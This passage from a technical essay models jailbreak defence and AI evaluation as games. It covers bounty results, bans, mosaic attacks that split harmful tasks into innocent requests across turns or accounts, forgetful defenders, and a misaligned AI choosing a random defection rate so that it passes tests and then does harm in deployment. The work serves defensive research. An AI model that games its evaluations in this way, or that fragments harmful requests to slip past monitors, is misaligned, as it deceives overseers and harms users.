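| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

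The final version clearly needs less computing than an earlier practical version, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. Anthropic puts the final version's addition at about 1%. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, but they would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The test questions and rewards had also changed since the first system was tested. Still, 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak.

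Other campaigns have published less. SecurityWeek reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its June 2026 release without finding a universal jailbreak. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, vetted testers look for a single prompt that gets the model to answer five biology questions, and a non-disclosure agreement covers everything they find. OpenAI has since doubled the top reward to $50,000.

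### The public test as a game

At each stage of the public test, the attacker sent a message, learned whether the system had blocked it, and read any answer. The attacker could also submit an answer to an automatic grader, which compared it with one from an unguarded model and returned a pass or a fail. Attackers were not banned for failing. The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and most of the people affected ran it again.

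The defender could see all of this but deliberately left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. It therefore had a single information set in the game tree and made its only move before the first request arrived. Against a fixed opponent, the attacker only has to search for a best response, so the result doesn't show how well a randomised or adaptive defence would have done.

The invited testers also had more help than a criminal would. They knew how the system was built. After submitting a report, they learned which answers had enough detail, and they could then try once more. A real attacker who cannot judge a recipe has to follow it to find out whether it works. The two-round test showed that such feedback can help an attacker.

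In ordinary use the defender has more moves. Anthropic runs stronger classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed, and exempts some customers from the restrictions after checking them by hand. It can also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. A model of the real service therefore needs defender information sets that depend on an account's history, and an attacker who learns less from each attempt and has no deadline.

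### Retries, bans and new accounts

If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An attacker that can make 300 attempts therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that each failure brings a ban with probability 10%. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and loses the account with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Otherwise it tries again. One account therefore succeeds before its ban with probability

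0.01/(0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%.

With ten independent accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.092)¹⁰, or about 62%.

The ban limits an account to about nine attempts on average but doesn't make any single attempt harder, so its value depends on how hard it is to get another account. The attacker needs about 11 accounts on average for its first success. If each costs $5, the attack costs about $55. If each requires a verified identity, the attack may not be worth trying. This assumes that the defender cannot link the accounts, as if it forgot what it had seen from earlier ones.

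Innocent users can also be banned. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests and each flag brings a ban with probability 10%, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of losing the account. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.38%, the chance is 32%.

Counting flags works much better than banning at random. If the defender bans an account at its tenth flag, the attacker gets at most ten attempts and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, almost the same as before. The user with 1,000 harmless requests and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% has less than one chance in a billion of reaching ten flags. The rule is harder on people whose work resembles an attack, such as a toxicologist who triggers the classifier with 1% of requests and would still lose the account more than half the time over 1,000 requests.

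The assumption of independent attempts suits an attack that the attacker already knows but that only occasionally works. When attackers search for a new attack, they learn from failures and can reuse a success, so their attempts are not independent. In the public test, all four complete passes came in the last two of seven days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, less than 1%. Participants needed time to work through the levels and learn what the classifiers missed, and the prizes may have kept them going.

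Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, attempts that use it may succeed nearly every time instead of 1% of the time, including for anyone else who gets hold of it. Banning the finder's account then does little good unless the developer also fixes the flaw.

### False alarms and the zero-sum model

When a classifier blocks a student's chemistry homework, the student and the developer both lose, but an attacker gains nothing. The game is therefore not zero-sum, which can matter a great deal in practice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests.

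A developer can include false alarms in the model and still use linear programming. The defender's loss from a false alarm depends on chance and on the defender's own moves, but not on the attacker's, so it goes in the payoff matrix row for the attacker's empty sequence, which was blank in the two-round test. Counting this loss as a gain for the attacker does not change the attacker's choices, because the attacker cannot affect that row. The game is then zero-sum again, as long as the other payoffs are opposed.

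In the game with two safeguards, suppose false alarms add 0.3 to the defender's loss for each request on which it runs the input filter. If the defender runs the filter with probability p, its loss is the larger of 0.2 + 0.6p and 0.6 − 0.6p, plus 0.3p. The loss is still smallest at p = 1/3, where it is 0.5. The attacker now sends disguised requests only a quarter of the time instead of half. It relies more on disguised answers, which the filter always stops, so running the filter remains worthwhile despite the false alarms. If this added loss rises above 0.6 per request, the defender should stop using the filter.

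### What testers and developers want

Bounties are a bigger problem for the zero-sum model, because the tester and the developer may both want the tester to succeed. Suppose an unreported flaw would cost the developer 10 on average through later misuse, while a repair costs 1 and the bounty is 2. A report then reduces the developer's loss from 10 to 3 and gives the tester 2, so both gain. In a zero-sum model, the tester's 2 would count as the developer's loss, and the developer's best test would be one that no tester could win.

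Real developers do the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers sample questions with marking schemes and found that this improved the reports. Salia Asanova, whose two-person team found the universal jailbreak in the public test, praised the "high return on investment for collaborative efforts". Her comment appears in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, which helped run the test.

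A tester's interests also differ from a real attacker's. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful invited testers had mostly exploited the marking scheme instead of getting past the classifiers. Testers had little reason to improve an answer once it had half the required detail, because that was enough for the payout. The later campaigns raised the top reward to $35,000, added 5% for each especially detailed answer, and moved money from partial successes to universal ones. Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose requests the classifiers blocked no more than 5% of the time, in case they had joined for the free access and weren't testing at all.

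Real attackers' gains also vary more than a pass-or-fail result can show. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The sequence form can easily represent these differences, since the payoff at a leaf can be any number, but somebody has to estimate the numbers.

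### Attacks missing from the model

An equilibrium protects the defender only against attacks included in the model, and the campaigns kept revealing others. One report from the invited testers at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. A model of the classifiers alone would not have included this error, however many prompts it listed.

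The two-stage system's bounty campaign produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the campaign found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Similarly, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that layered safeguards stopped every clearly harmful request under an ordinary attack, but a staged attack succeeded on 71% of them.

A test that finds no universal jailbreak does not rule out later ones, even if future attackers resemble the testers. If 198,000 independent attempts produce no universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as one in 66,000, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of finding none. A million similar attempts at that rate would produce about 15. The test sets no upper limit on the success rate of attackers with different skills or tools.

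A defender can add an unknown attack to the model, but the benefit is limited. Suppose the attack succeeds half the time whichever safeguard is running. In the game with two safeguards, the value rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and any probability between 1/6 and 1/2 of running the input filter is now optimal. If the greatest danger comes from an attack that neither safeguard addresses, refining the mixture does not help, and the developer would do better to spend the money on finding that attack.

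### Repair between rounds

When a developer learns of a new attack, it usually changes the safeguards, and the old equilibrium may no longer apply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The fix therefore changed both the attacker's chance of success and the rate of false alarms.

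The developer could update the payoffs after each repair and solve the game again. But this would treat each round as a separate game, whereas a patient attacker plans for repairs. If using a flaw is likely to expose it, the attacker may save it for a valuable target. Modelling this requires adding the discovery and repair of each flaw to the game tree, which makes the tree much larger.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, avoid the tree by asking how long repeated testing takes to remove every flaw. Their model starts with at most N flaws and makes three assumptions:

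- In each round, testers find any given remaining flaw with probability at least e, whatever has happened so far. (Here e is not the base of natural logarithms.)
- The developer repairs every flaw they find before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

A given flaw survives one round with probability at most 1 − e, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)ᵗ. Whether or not the flaws are independent, the probability that at least one of the N survives is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most N(1 − e)ᵗ.

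With 1,000 flaws and e = 0.05, this bound falls below 5% after 194 rounds. With a million flaws it takes 328, so a thousand times as many flaws adds only 134 rounds. Halving e has a larger effect, raising the time for 1,000 flaws from 194 rounds to 392. It also takes 392 rounds if testers still find each flaw 5% of the time but half of the repairs fail at random. The time required therefore depends mainly on the flaw that is hardest to find and repair.

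None of these assumptions is safe for a chatbot. If testers all use similar methods, they may have no chance of finding certain flaws, and then e is zero and the bound never falls. The experts who broke the two-stage system, for example, found flaws that the bounty hunters had missed. A repair may also stop only the exact attack that was reported, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can weaken a model's earlier protections.

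New flaws may also appear during testing, since longer conversations and new tools create new ways to attack. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if every flaw remains discoverable after it appears, the developer will eventually repair each one, but there may always be others. For example, if each round adds one new flaw and testers have a 5% chance per round of finding each existing flaw, about 20 flaws will remain open on average, however long testing goes on.

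Attackers are also searching during those rounds. Suppose that in each round testers find a given flaw with probability 5% and attackers with probability 1%, and that the developer is counted as first if both find it in the same round. The attackers then find it first about 16% of the time. With ten independent flaws, the chance that they find at least one first is 82%, even though the developer will eventually repair all ten.

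Majumdar and Chavan therefore add a Stackelberg game in which the defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws early and on repairing them after an attack, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to fund both, one or neither. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten the time a system stays compromised without making a compromise less likely.

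## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests, and a defender that forgets

A forger can spread the job of faking a certificate over several innocent-looking questions to a chatbot, such as what official document paper is made of. A collector might ask the same question, so a safeguard that reads one request at a time has to treat both people alike. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues call this way of splitting a task a mosaic attack. The question about paper comes from one of their test conversations.

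The obvious remedy is to remember what the user asked before. The sequence form also requires a defender with perfect recall, but many real safeguards keep little or no record of earlier interactions.

### The mosaic game

In each of N turns, the user sends a prompt and the chatbot answers or refuses without knowing whether the user's objective is malicious or benign. The attacker remembers the whole conversation. Harm depends on the conversation as a whole, so a mosaic can be harmful even if each exchange in it is harmless on its own.

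The defender gets −1 if a malicious user ends up with something harmful and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the opposite. Usefulness to benign users is scored separately, from 0 to 1. The model assumes nothing about how many users are malicious. Its guarantees have to hold for the worst malicious objective and the worst benign one.

La Malfa and colleagues compare three kinds of defender:

- A stateless defender sees only the current prompt.
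- A perfect-recall defender sees the whole conversation.
- A watchman defender sees the current prompt and a running summary. A program, the watchman, updates the summary each turn from the old summary, the last answer and the new prompt.

### Why a short memory is not enough

Suppose one question completes a harmful task in one conversation and meets an honest need in another. A stateless defender answers it with the same probability p in both, so an attacker that leads up to the question succeeds with probability at least p. To stop every such attack, the defender must set p to 0, and then the honest user gets no answer. Randomising only lets the defender choose how much helpfulness to give up for safety. If it answers one time in ten, it helps one honest user in ten and one attacker in ten.

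A longer window does not solve the problem if it is still shorter than the conversation. Suppose two conversations differ only in the first prompt, which reveals a harmful purpose in one and is innocent in the other. If the defender sees only the last 20 prompts, an attacker can send 19 fillers between the first prompt and the final question, and the defender can no longer tell the two conversations apart.

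The proof assumes that the window contains only prompts. If the defender could also reread its own answers, it could preserve information indefinitely, for example by including a certain phrase in its answers whenever a conversation looked suspicious and repeating it in later ones.

### What a watchman has to remember

A point in the conversation is unsafe if answering there could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. A watchman is exact if it never gives the same summary to a safe point and an unsafe one. With an exact watchman, the defender can answer at safe points and refuse at unsafe ones.

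This defence never fails. In any conversation, the defender gives its last answer at a safe point and refuses everything after it, so by the definition of "safe" no harm can follow. If it never answers, the conversation is harmless because the theorem assumes that refusals alone cannot complete a mosaic.

The defender is also useful if honest users need answers only at safe points and one answer suits all the honest users who share a prompt and a summary. The first condition is demanding. If the forger's entire conversation looks exactly like the collector's, the defender cannot tell them apart, however much it remembers.

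An exact watchman may need a great many states. Suppose a task has m fragments, an attacker can collect them in any order, and any answer is harmful once all of them have appeared. If the watchman used the same state for two different sets of fragments, the attacker could send the fragments missing from one of them. This would complete the task in one conversation but not in the other, and the watchman could not distinguish the two. It therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2ᵐ sets. With 20 fragments that is 1,048,576 states. A list of 20 yes-or-no marks is enough to record the current state, but a program that solves the game has to account for every possible state.

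Recognising when harmless requests add up to a harmful task is a separate problem. Suppose the defender has kept 20 items and can only query a black box about whether a particular subset, together with the new prompt, is harmful. If the answer for one subset reveals nothing about the others, the defender may need all 2²⁰ queries to be certain. A randomised method that is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least a third of that number on average. This model is pessimistic. If adding information never makes a harmful collection harmless, one query about all 20 items is enough to tell whether any subset is harmful.

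### Error rates and certificates

No real classifier is exact. If a watchman misses an unsafe point with probability at most δ, an attacker succeeds with probability at most Nδ in a conversation of N turns. With a miss rate of 0.1% and 50 turns, the bound is 5%. But if the usefulness of a conversation is the sum of the usefulness of its answers, a false-alarm rate of 5% removes at most 5% of that usefulness, however long the conversation. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that in long conversations a developer should accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

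In this bound, δ is the miss rate at the worst possible point, with the watchman making a fresh random judgement each time, so a miss rate from a test set can't be substituted for it. A deterministic classifier that misses a single unsafe conversation has a worst-case miss rate of 100%, even if that conversation almost never occurs in the test data, because an attacker can choose to have that conversation.

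The same gap appears in learning. Suppose there are 100 known fragments, and some unknown set of them is dangerous in combination. A simple learner keeps only the fragments that appear in every harmful example. After about 7,200 labelled conversations, it has a 95% chance of an error rate below 1% on similar conversations, and any remaining errors are harmful conversations it fails to flag.

A safety certificate requires far more training conversations. Suppose the dangerous set has five of the 100 fragments and no training conversation contains more than ten. The developer wants the monitor to catch the dangerous combination with probability 95%, whichever one it is. There are about 75 million combinations, and each conversation covers at most 252 of them. By La Malfa and colleagues' bound, a monitor with that guarantee after 10,000 conversations would on average have to refuse at least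 88% of all five-fragment combinations even though they are safe, because the conversations cover too few combinations to show which ones it can allow.

### Maximising usefulness under a safety constraint

When the payoffs count only harm, refusing everything is optimal, so La Malfa and colleagues consider only defenders that never fail and look for the one most useful to the benign user it serves worst. The watchman defender is the best of these under two assumptions. First, usefulness must add up turn byturn, since otherwise a poor answer now might allow a better one later. Second, wherever the watchman refuses a benign user, some attacker must be able to reach the same prompt and summary and use any answer given there to cause harm.

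If the game is small enough to write out and the defender has perfect recall, a developer could solve the constrained problem with the sequence form. When each benign user behaves in a known way, usefulness is linear in the defender's realisation plan. The linear programme would maximise a number h, require usefulness of at least h for every benign objective, and keep the value of every malicious attacker's best response at zero. The developer could also replace the zero with a small tolerance to see how much usefulness increases when a little risk is allowed.

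### Training on three-turn mosaics

The self-play experiments used three-turn conversations. The training data came from 915 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless requests, with 100 of each held back for testing. The percentages in the table are averages over three versions saved during training.

| Model and test | Attack success, both untrained | Trained attacker only | Trained defender only | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
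|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, held-back goals | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B, held-back goals | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 50.8 | 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, held-back goals | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildJailbreak | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 | – |

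On WildJailbreak, the Qwen attacker's gain and both DeepSeek changes could be due to chance. This may be partly because many of these goals are hard to split. When a model tried to divide 40,000 of them into fragments, another model judged that only 38.8% kept their original meaning. The researchers also tested on AdvBench, another collection, but 475 of its 520 goals were in the training data.

Training did help the Qwen defender against a stronger opponent. In a separate test on 1,040 goals, the trained attacker succeeded 23.5% of the time against the original defender and 10.9% against the trained one. Training also raised the defender's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.1% to 7.4%. Against Crescendo, a different attack that escalates gradually, Gemma's failure rate fell from 73% to 61%, but Qwen's fell only from 28% to 27%.

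It is hard to tell how far the defenders learnt to put fragments together. Qwen's refusal rate on harmful goals rose from 27% to 42% in the first turn, when there was nothing yet to combine, which looks more like general caution. Gemma's barely changed in the first turn but rose from 7% to 22% in the third, as expected of a defender that follows the conversation. An untrained copy of each model served as its judge. More importantly for the theory, the defenders could see all three turns, so the experiments do not test a watchman or any other defender with limited memory.

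### A defender that loses track of the round

A watchman defender may give the same summary to conversations in which it acted differently, so it may lack perfect recall. The blind version of the two-round test shows how this affects the sequence form. In this test, a defender that knows the round splits its one deep review equally between the two rounds and holds the attacker to 0.

Now suppose the review runs on a server that keeps no log. The server can check whether the review is still available, but not which round is being played, so it has to run the review with the same probability r whenever it is still available. The review then happens in round one with probability r, in round two with probability r(1 − r), and not at all with probability (1 − r)².

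Attacking at once earns the attacker 1 − 2r. Waiting and then attacking earns 1 − 2r(1 − r), which is never less. The defender minimises this by choosing r = 1/2, which still gives the attacker 1/2. Always waiting therefore guarantees the attacker at least 1/2, so the value of the game rises from 0 to 1/2. If the server records one bit showing whether round one is over, the value returns to 0.

In the sequence form, the defender now has weights y(R) for reviewing round one, y(S) for saving the review, and y(SR) for saving it and then using it in round two. Both decisions belong to the same information set, so the defender must review with the same probability in each:

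y(SR)/y(S) = y(R)/y(∅), and therefore y(SR) = y(R)·(1 − y(R)).

Without this nonlinear constraint, the linear programme would set y(R) and y(SR) to 1/2 and report a value of 0, which is wrong by 1/2. To play that plan, the server would have to review with probability 1/2 in round one and with certainty in round two, which it cannot do.

With n rounds, the attacker does best to wait for the last one, because each earlier round gives the server another chance to use up its review. The defender's best choice is r = 1/n, and the value is 1 − (2/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

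| Rounds, with one review | Value, round known | Value, round unknown | Cost of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Game theorists call this kind of forgetting absentmindedness, meaning that a player can pass through the same information set more than once in one play of the game. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study how much a player gains when perfect recall is restored. They find no general limit on the gain, and relate its size to the game's chance moves and to how often a player can revisit an information set.

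### Separate coins and shared coins

By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can replace a mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy without lowering their expected payoff. For a player who forgets, either kind of strategy can be better, depending on the game.

The server with no log needs a behaviour strategy, which tosses a new coin for each decision. If the server instead picked a complete plan at random at the start, its only options would be "review when you can" and "never review". Neither ever reviews round two, so an attacker that waits would always succeed. The behaviour strategy lowers the attacker's chance of success to 1/2.

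One shared random draw is better than separate draws when two parts of the defence have to match. Suppose an attacker sends both halves of a harmful task from one of two accounts, A or B. One reviewer can check one account for the first half, and another can check one account for the second half. They catch the attack only if both pick the attacker's account. If they use one coin toss to send them both to the same account, they catch the attack half the time. If they choose separately, with probabilities p and q of picking A, they catch an attack from A with probability pq and one from B with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). At least one of these probabilities is 1/4 or less, so 1/4 is the most they can guarantee.

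The two reviewers share a goal, so game theory can treat them as one player that forgets its first choice before making its second. This player can guarantee a detection rate of only 1/4, yet the attacker cannot hold the rate below 1/2, because both reviewers could always read whichever account the attacker uses more often. The two numbers would be equal if the game had a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies, so it has none. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives a football example in which a penalty taker picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, picks again before the kick, and can score only if the two choices match. One shared random draw for both choices restores the equilibrium there too.

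### How hard forgetful games are

The attacker's payoff against the server with no log, 1 − 2r + 2r², is a polynomial in r, as is typical in games with imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that any polynomial in a player's move probabilities is the payoff of some such game. Playing these games well is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials. They find the problem NP-hard even for a player with no opponent and no absentmindedness, in trees only three moves deep.

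The NP-hardness result in Koller and Megiddo's *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form* (1992) holds even when only one player is forgetful. Later researchers studied which kinds of forgetting make the problem hard. The mildest kind is A-loss recall, in which a player forgets only what it did at an earlier decision, or things it could trace back to that decision. It still knows that it made the decision. A defender that remembers running a safeguard in stage one, but not which safeguard, has A-loss recall.

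The table shows how hard it is to find the defender's best behaviour strategy. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) collected the results, except for those in the last row, which come from *Imperfect-Recall Games*.

| Who forgets | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Polynomial |
| Attacker, with A-loss recall | Polynomial |
| Defender, with A-loss recall, against a fixed attacker | Polynomial |
| Defender, with A-loss recall, against an attacker that responds | NP-hard |
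| Both, without absentmindedness | Harder still, even to approximate |

The last problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe such problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step.

A-loss recall thus helps a forgetful defender little against an attacker with a good memory, unless the defender can also use a shared random draw. If the defender draws a complete plan at the start and can look it up later, it can work out what it must have done earlier, so a defender with A-loss recall has lost nothing. A developer can then solve the perfect-recall version of the game with the ordinary linear programme and play the result by drawing one plan. The draw does not recover anything the defender has forgotten about the attacker.

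Some games that lack A-loss recall can be reordered into equivalent games that have it. In an example from Gimbert and colleagues, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after the roll of a die. Alice knows something about the roll, and Bob knows nothing about the roll or Alice's choice. Treated as a single player, the team forgets what Alice knew, so it does not have A-loss recall. But neither sees the other's choice, so Bob can choose first without changing the game, and in that order the team has A-loss recall. Their algorithm finds such a reordering, if there is one, in time proportional to the size of the tree. Every game without absentmindedness has some equivalent game with A-loss recall, but for certain trees with about n² leaves, the smallest such equivalent has about 2ⁿ leaves.

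Poker researchers, whose abstractions can also make a player forget, instead used "well-formed" abstractions, in which counterfactual regret minimisation still finds an approximate equilibrium. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) points out that the conditions for a well-formed abstraction are strict and can prevent a developer from making the game small enough.

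Teams are the other main source of forgetful players. Bridge partners, who cannot see each other's cards, are the motivating case in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020). If partners may agree on a joint random plan before play, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is NP-hard in general, according to the review in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026). One existing algorithm adds joint plans one at a time, finding each with an integer programme and then solving a linear programme over all the plans found so far.

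### Unlinked accounts and stateless filters

An attacker can split a harmful task across five accounts and remember what it did with each, while a defender that cannot link the accounts must judge each one separately. If each account requests only one harmless fragment of the task, even a perfectly accurate monitor on each account will find nothing unsafe.

Refusing requests at random hardly helps. Suppose the attacker needs five fragments and the defender refuses each request with probability 10%. The attacker gets all five on the first attempt 59% of the time. If it retries each refused request once from a new account, it gets them all 95% of the time. Using several people instead of several accounts doesn't change these odds. La Malfa and colleagues prove that attackers who share what they know and coordinate their moves are equivalent to a single attacker.

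A stateless filter has the same weakness within one conversation, but the remedy is fairly simple: filters on different servers can share a record of the conversation. That record has to include the details that could make the next answer dangerous, which an ordinary summary, written to help the chatbot continue the conversation, may drop. A developer may also have good reasons not to keep records. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that would benefit from information about the driver's skill but may not store information about the driver. A list of 20 marks reveals less than a transcript, but it still records which dangerous subjects a person has asked about. If the developer can keep only part of the history, it has to decide which part, a problem that Berker and colleagues also study.

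Linking accounts extends the record to everything one person does, and attackers can get through if too few accounts are linked. But linking requires users to prove who they are, and a mistaken link can make different people's harmless requests look like parts of one harmful task. Suppose that 1% of honest users ask about each of a task's five fragments, independently of one another. If the defender treats 100 people on a university network as one user, there is about a 10% chance that the group will have asked about all five. With 1,000 people it almost certainly will have, and the defender would refuse them all.

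Of the remedies, a shared random seed takes the fewest resources, since servers or reviewers can use it to coordinate their checks without storing anything about users. In the example with two reviewers, it doubles the detection rate. But the defender still doesn't know what an attacker has already asked, and a server with no record of the current round also needs a clock. An attacker that obtained the seed would know every check in advance, whereas with separate draws it would have to learn each one.

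### Separate teams of testers

In a bounty programme, the attackers, taken together, may be the forgetful player. Several teams work on the same chatbot, but competition or a non-disclosure agreement stops them from sharing what they find. One team may discover how to get the first half of a dangerous procedure and another the second half, without either knowing that the task is complete.

A defence that is safe against a fully coordinated group is also safe against the same people working separately. The reverse isn't always true, so testing with separate teams can make a defence look stronger than it is against an attacker that combines their methods. The developer can let teams share findings, but one early discovery may then draw them all towards the same kind of attack. The developer can also pool the teams' reports and have a new team try to combine the methods in them.

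A developer modelling such a programme can treat all the testers as one attacker with perfect recall. This overestimates the testers' abilities, but the resulting bound also holds against a coordinated adversary with the same moves. If the defender keeps full records too, the sequence form applies again.

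## An AI system that cannot tell a test from real use

So far, the attacker has been a person or program outside the system under test, but the system itself may also be the attacker. A coding assistant, for example, might write secure code while its developer is checking it, then insert security holes once customers rely on it. In the last section, a defender did worse when it lost track of the round. In this section, the attacker cannot tell whether it is in a test or in real use, which helps the defender.

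### The evaluation game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models the problem as an evaluation game. A developer tests one copy of an AI system, which either complies (does the task properly) or defects (does harm). The developer sees the result and decides whether to deploy the system. If the developer deploys it, a second copy faces the same choice in the real world. An aligned system always aims to comply. A misaligned one gains by defecting in real use and gets nothing if it isn't deployed.

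"Misaligned" describes only how the system behaves and does not imply that it wants anything. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleanly in emissions tests because their software detected the tests.

Both copies have the same goal, so they count as one player in the game. If the test looks exactly like real use and the second copy has no memory of the first, this player has a single information set that covers both situations. The player passes through that set twice in one play, so it is absentminded, like the server with no log, and the usual linear programme again does not apply. A developer can cause this forgetting by starting each copy from the same state.

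### A thousand tests of a coding assistant

In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, customers will use a coding assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the developer puts the probability that the assistant is misaligned at 50%. The developer then runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if they reveal no defection.

A naive calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of inputs, independently each time. It would then pass on all 1,000 test inputs with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned assistant always passes, so after a perfect result the odds of misalignment fall from even to about 1 in 23,000.

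The fixed 1% defection rate is the weak point, because a strategic system would choose its rate with the tests in mind. Suppose the tests catch every defection and a misaligned system's payoff is the number of its defections in real use. If it can tell tests from real use, it complies in all 1,000 tests and then defects in all 10,000 real uses. Aligned and misaligned systems both pass, so the developer learns nothing from the tests.

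If it cannot tell them apart, it has to defect with the same probability p on every input. Its expected number of defections in use is

10,000 · p · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

A higher p leads to more defections after deployment but makes deployment less likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is p = 1/1001.

| Misaligned system | Chance of passing | Defections if deployed | Expected defections | Probability of misalignment after a clean test |
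|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% rate | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 | 0.004% |
| Can tell tests from use | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Cannot tell | 37% | 10 | 3.7 | 27% |

A clean test is therefore much weaker evidence of alignment than the naive calculation suggests. It still limits the harm, whatever the system's goals. The expected number of defections is at most 3.7 for any value of p, so the bound covers every system that defects independently and at the same rate throughout. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the bound would fall to about 0.37.

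### Why the system has to randomise

A system that always complies scores 0 because it never defects in use, and one that always defects also scores 0 because it fails the first test. Defecting at random scores 3.7. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a single player with perfect recall never needs to randomise, because some fixed plan always does at least as well. But this system, like the server with no log, lacks perfect recall and needs a fresh random draw for each input.

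With one test and one use, the game is the same as a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. An absentminded driver has to take the second of two exits to get home, but at each exit he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit corresponds to defecting in the test. If he always leaves, or never does, he never gets home. If he leaves with probability 1/2 each time, he gets home one time in four.

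### Causal and evidential reasoning

The rate of 1/1001 is best for someone planning the whole game in advance. A copy that reconsiders the plan partway through has to work out what else would change if it acted differently now. Decision theorists give two conflicting answers, which lead to different equilibria.

Under evidential decision theory, a player that changes its rate on the present input takes this as evidence that it makes the same change every time it reaches the information set. Under causal decision theory, the player assumes that the change affects only the present input and that it keeps its old strategy everywhere else. Under either theory, a strategy is an equilibrium if the player has no reason to change it at any information set.

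An evidential reasoner with only one information set compares rates that apply to every input. It would make the same comparison if it planned in advance, so 1/1001 is the only evidential equilibrium.

A causal reasoner needs to estimate whether its present input is a test or a real use. If it defects at a rate of 1/1001, it faces an average of 633 tests and 3,681 real uses per play, since it often fails before deployment. Counting each of these occasions equally, the present input is a real use with probability 85%, and defecting there gains 1. Otherwise it is a test, and defecting loses an average of 5.8 later defections. The expected gain and loss are both about 0.85, so the system has no reason to change its rate, and 1/1001 is also a causal equilibrium.

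Always defecting is a second causal equilibrium. A system with this strategy only ever faces the first test. Complying there alone would gain it nothing, because it would then defect at the second test. An evidential reasoner would abandon the strategy, because complying more often on every input would give it some chance of deployment. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows more generally that every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but not the reverse. The always-defect equilibrium benefits the developer, because the first test exposes the system.

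### When complying has a price

So far, complying in real use has been worth nothing to the misaligned system. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study one that would rather stay undeployed than comply. If complying is worth u per use and defecting is worth 1, the best defection rate is

p = 1 − (1/(1 − u)) · (1000/1001),

or 0 if this is negative. Small changes in u make a large difference.

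| Value of complying, u | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Expected defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.09% | 0.002% | 0.002 |
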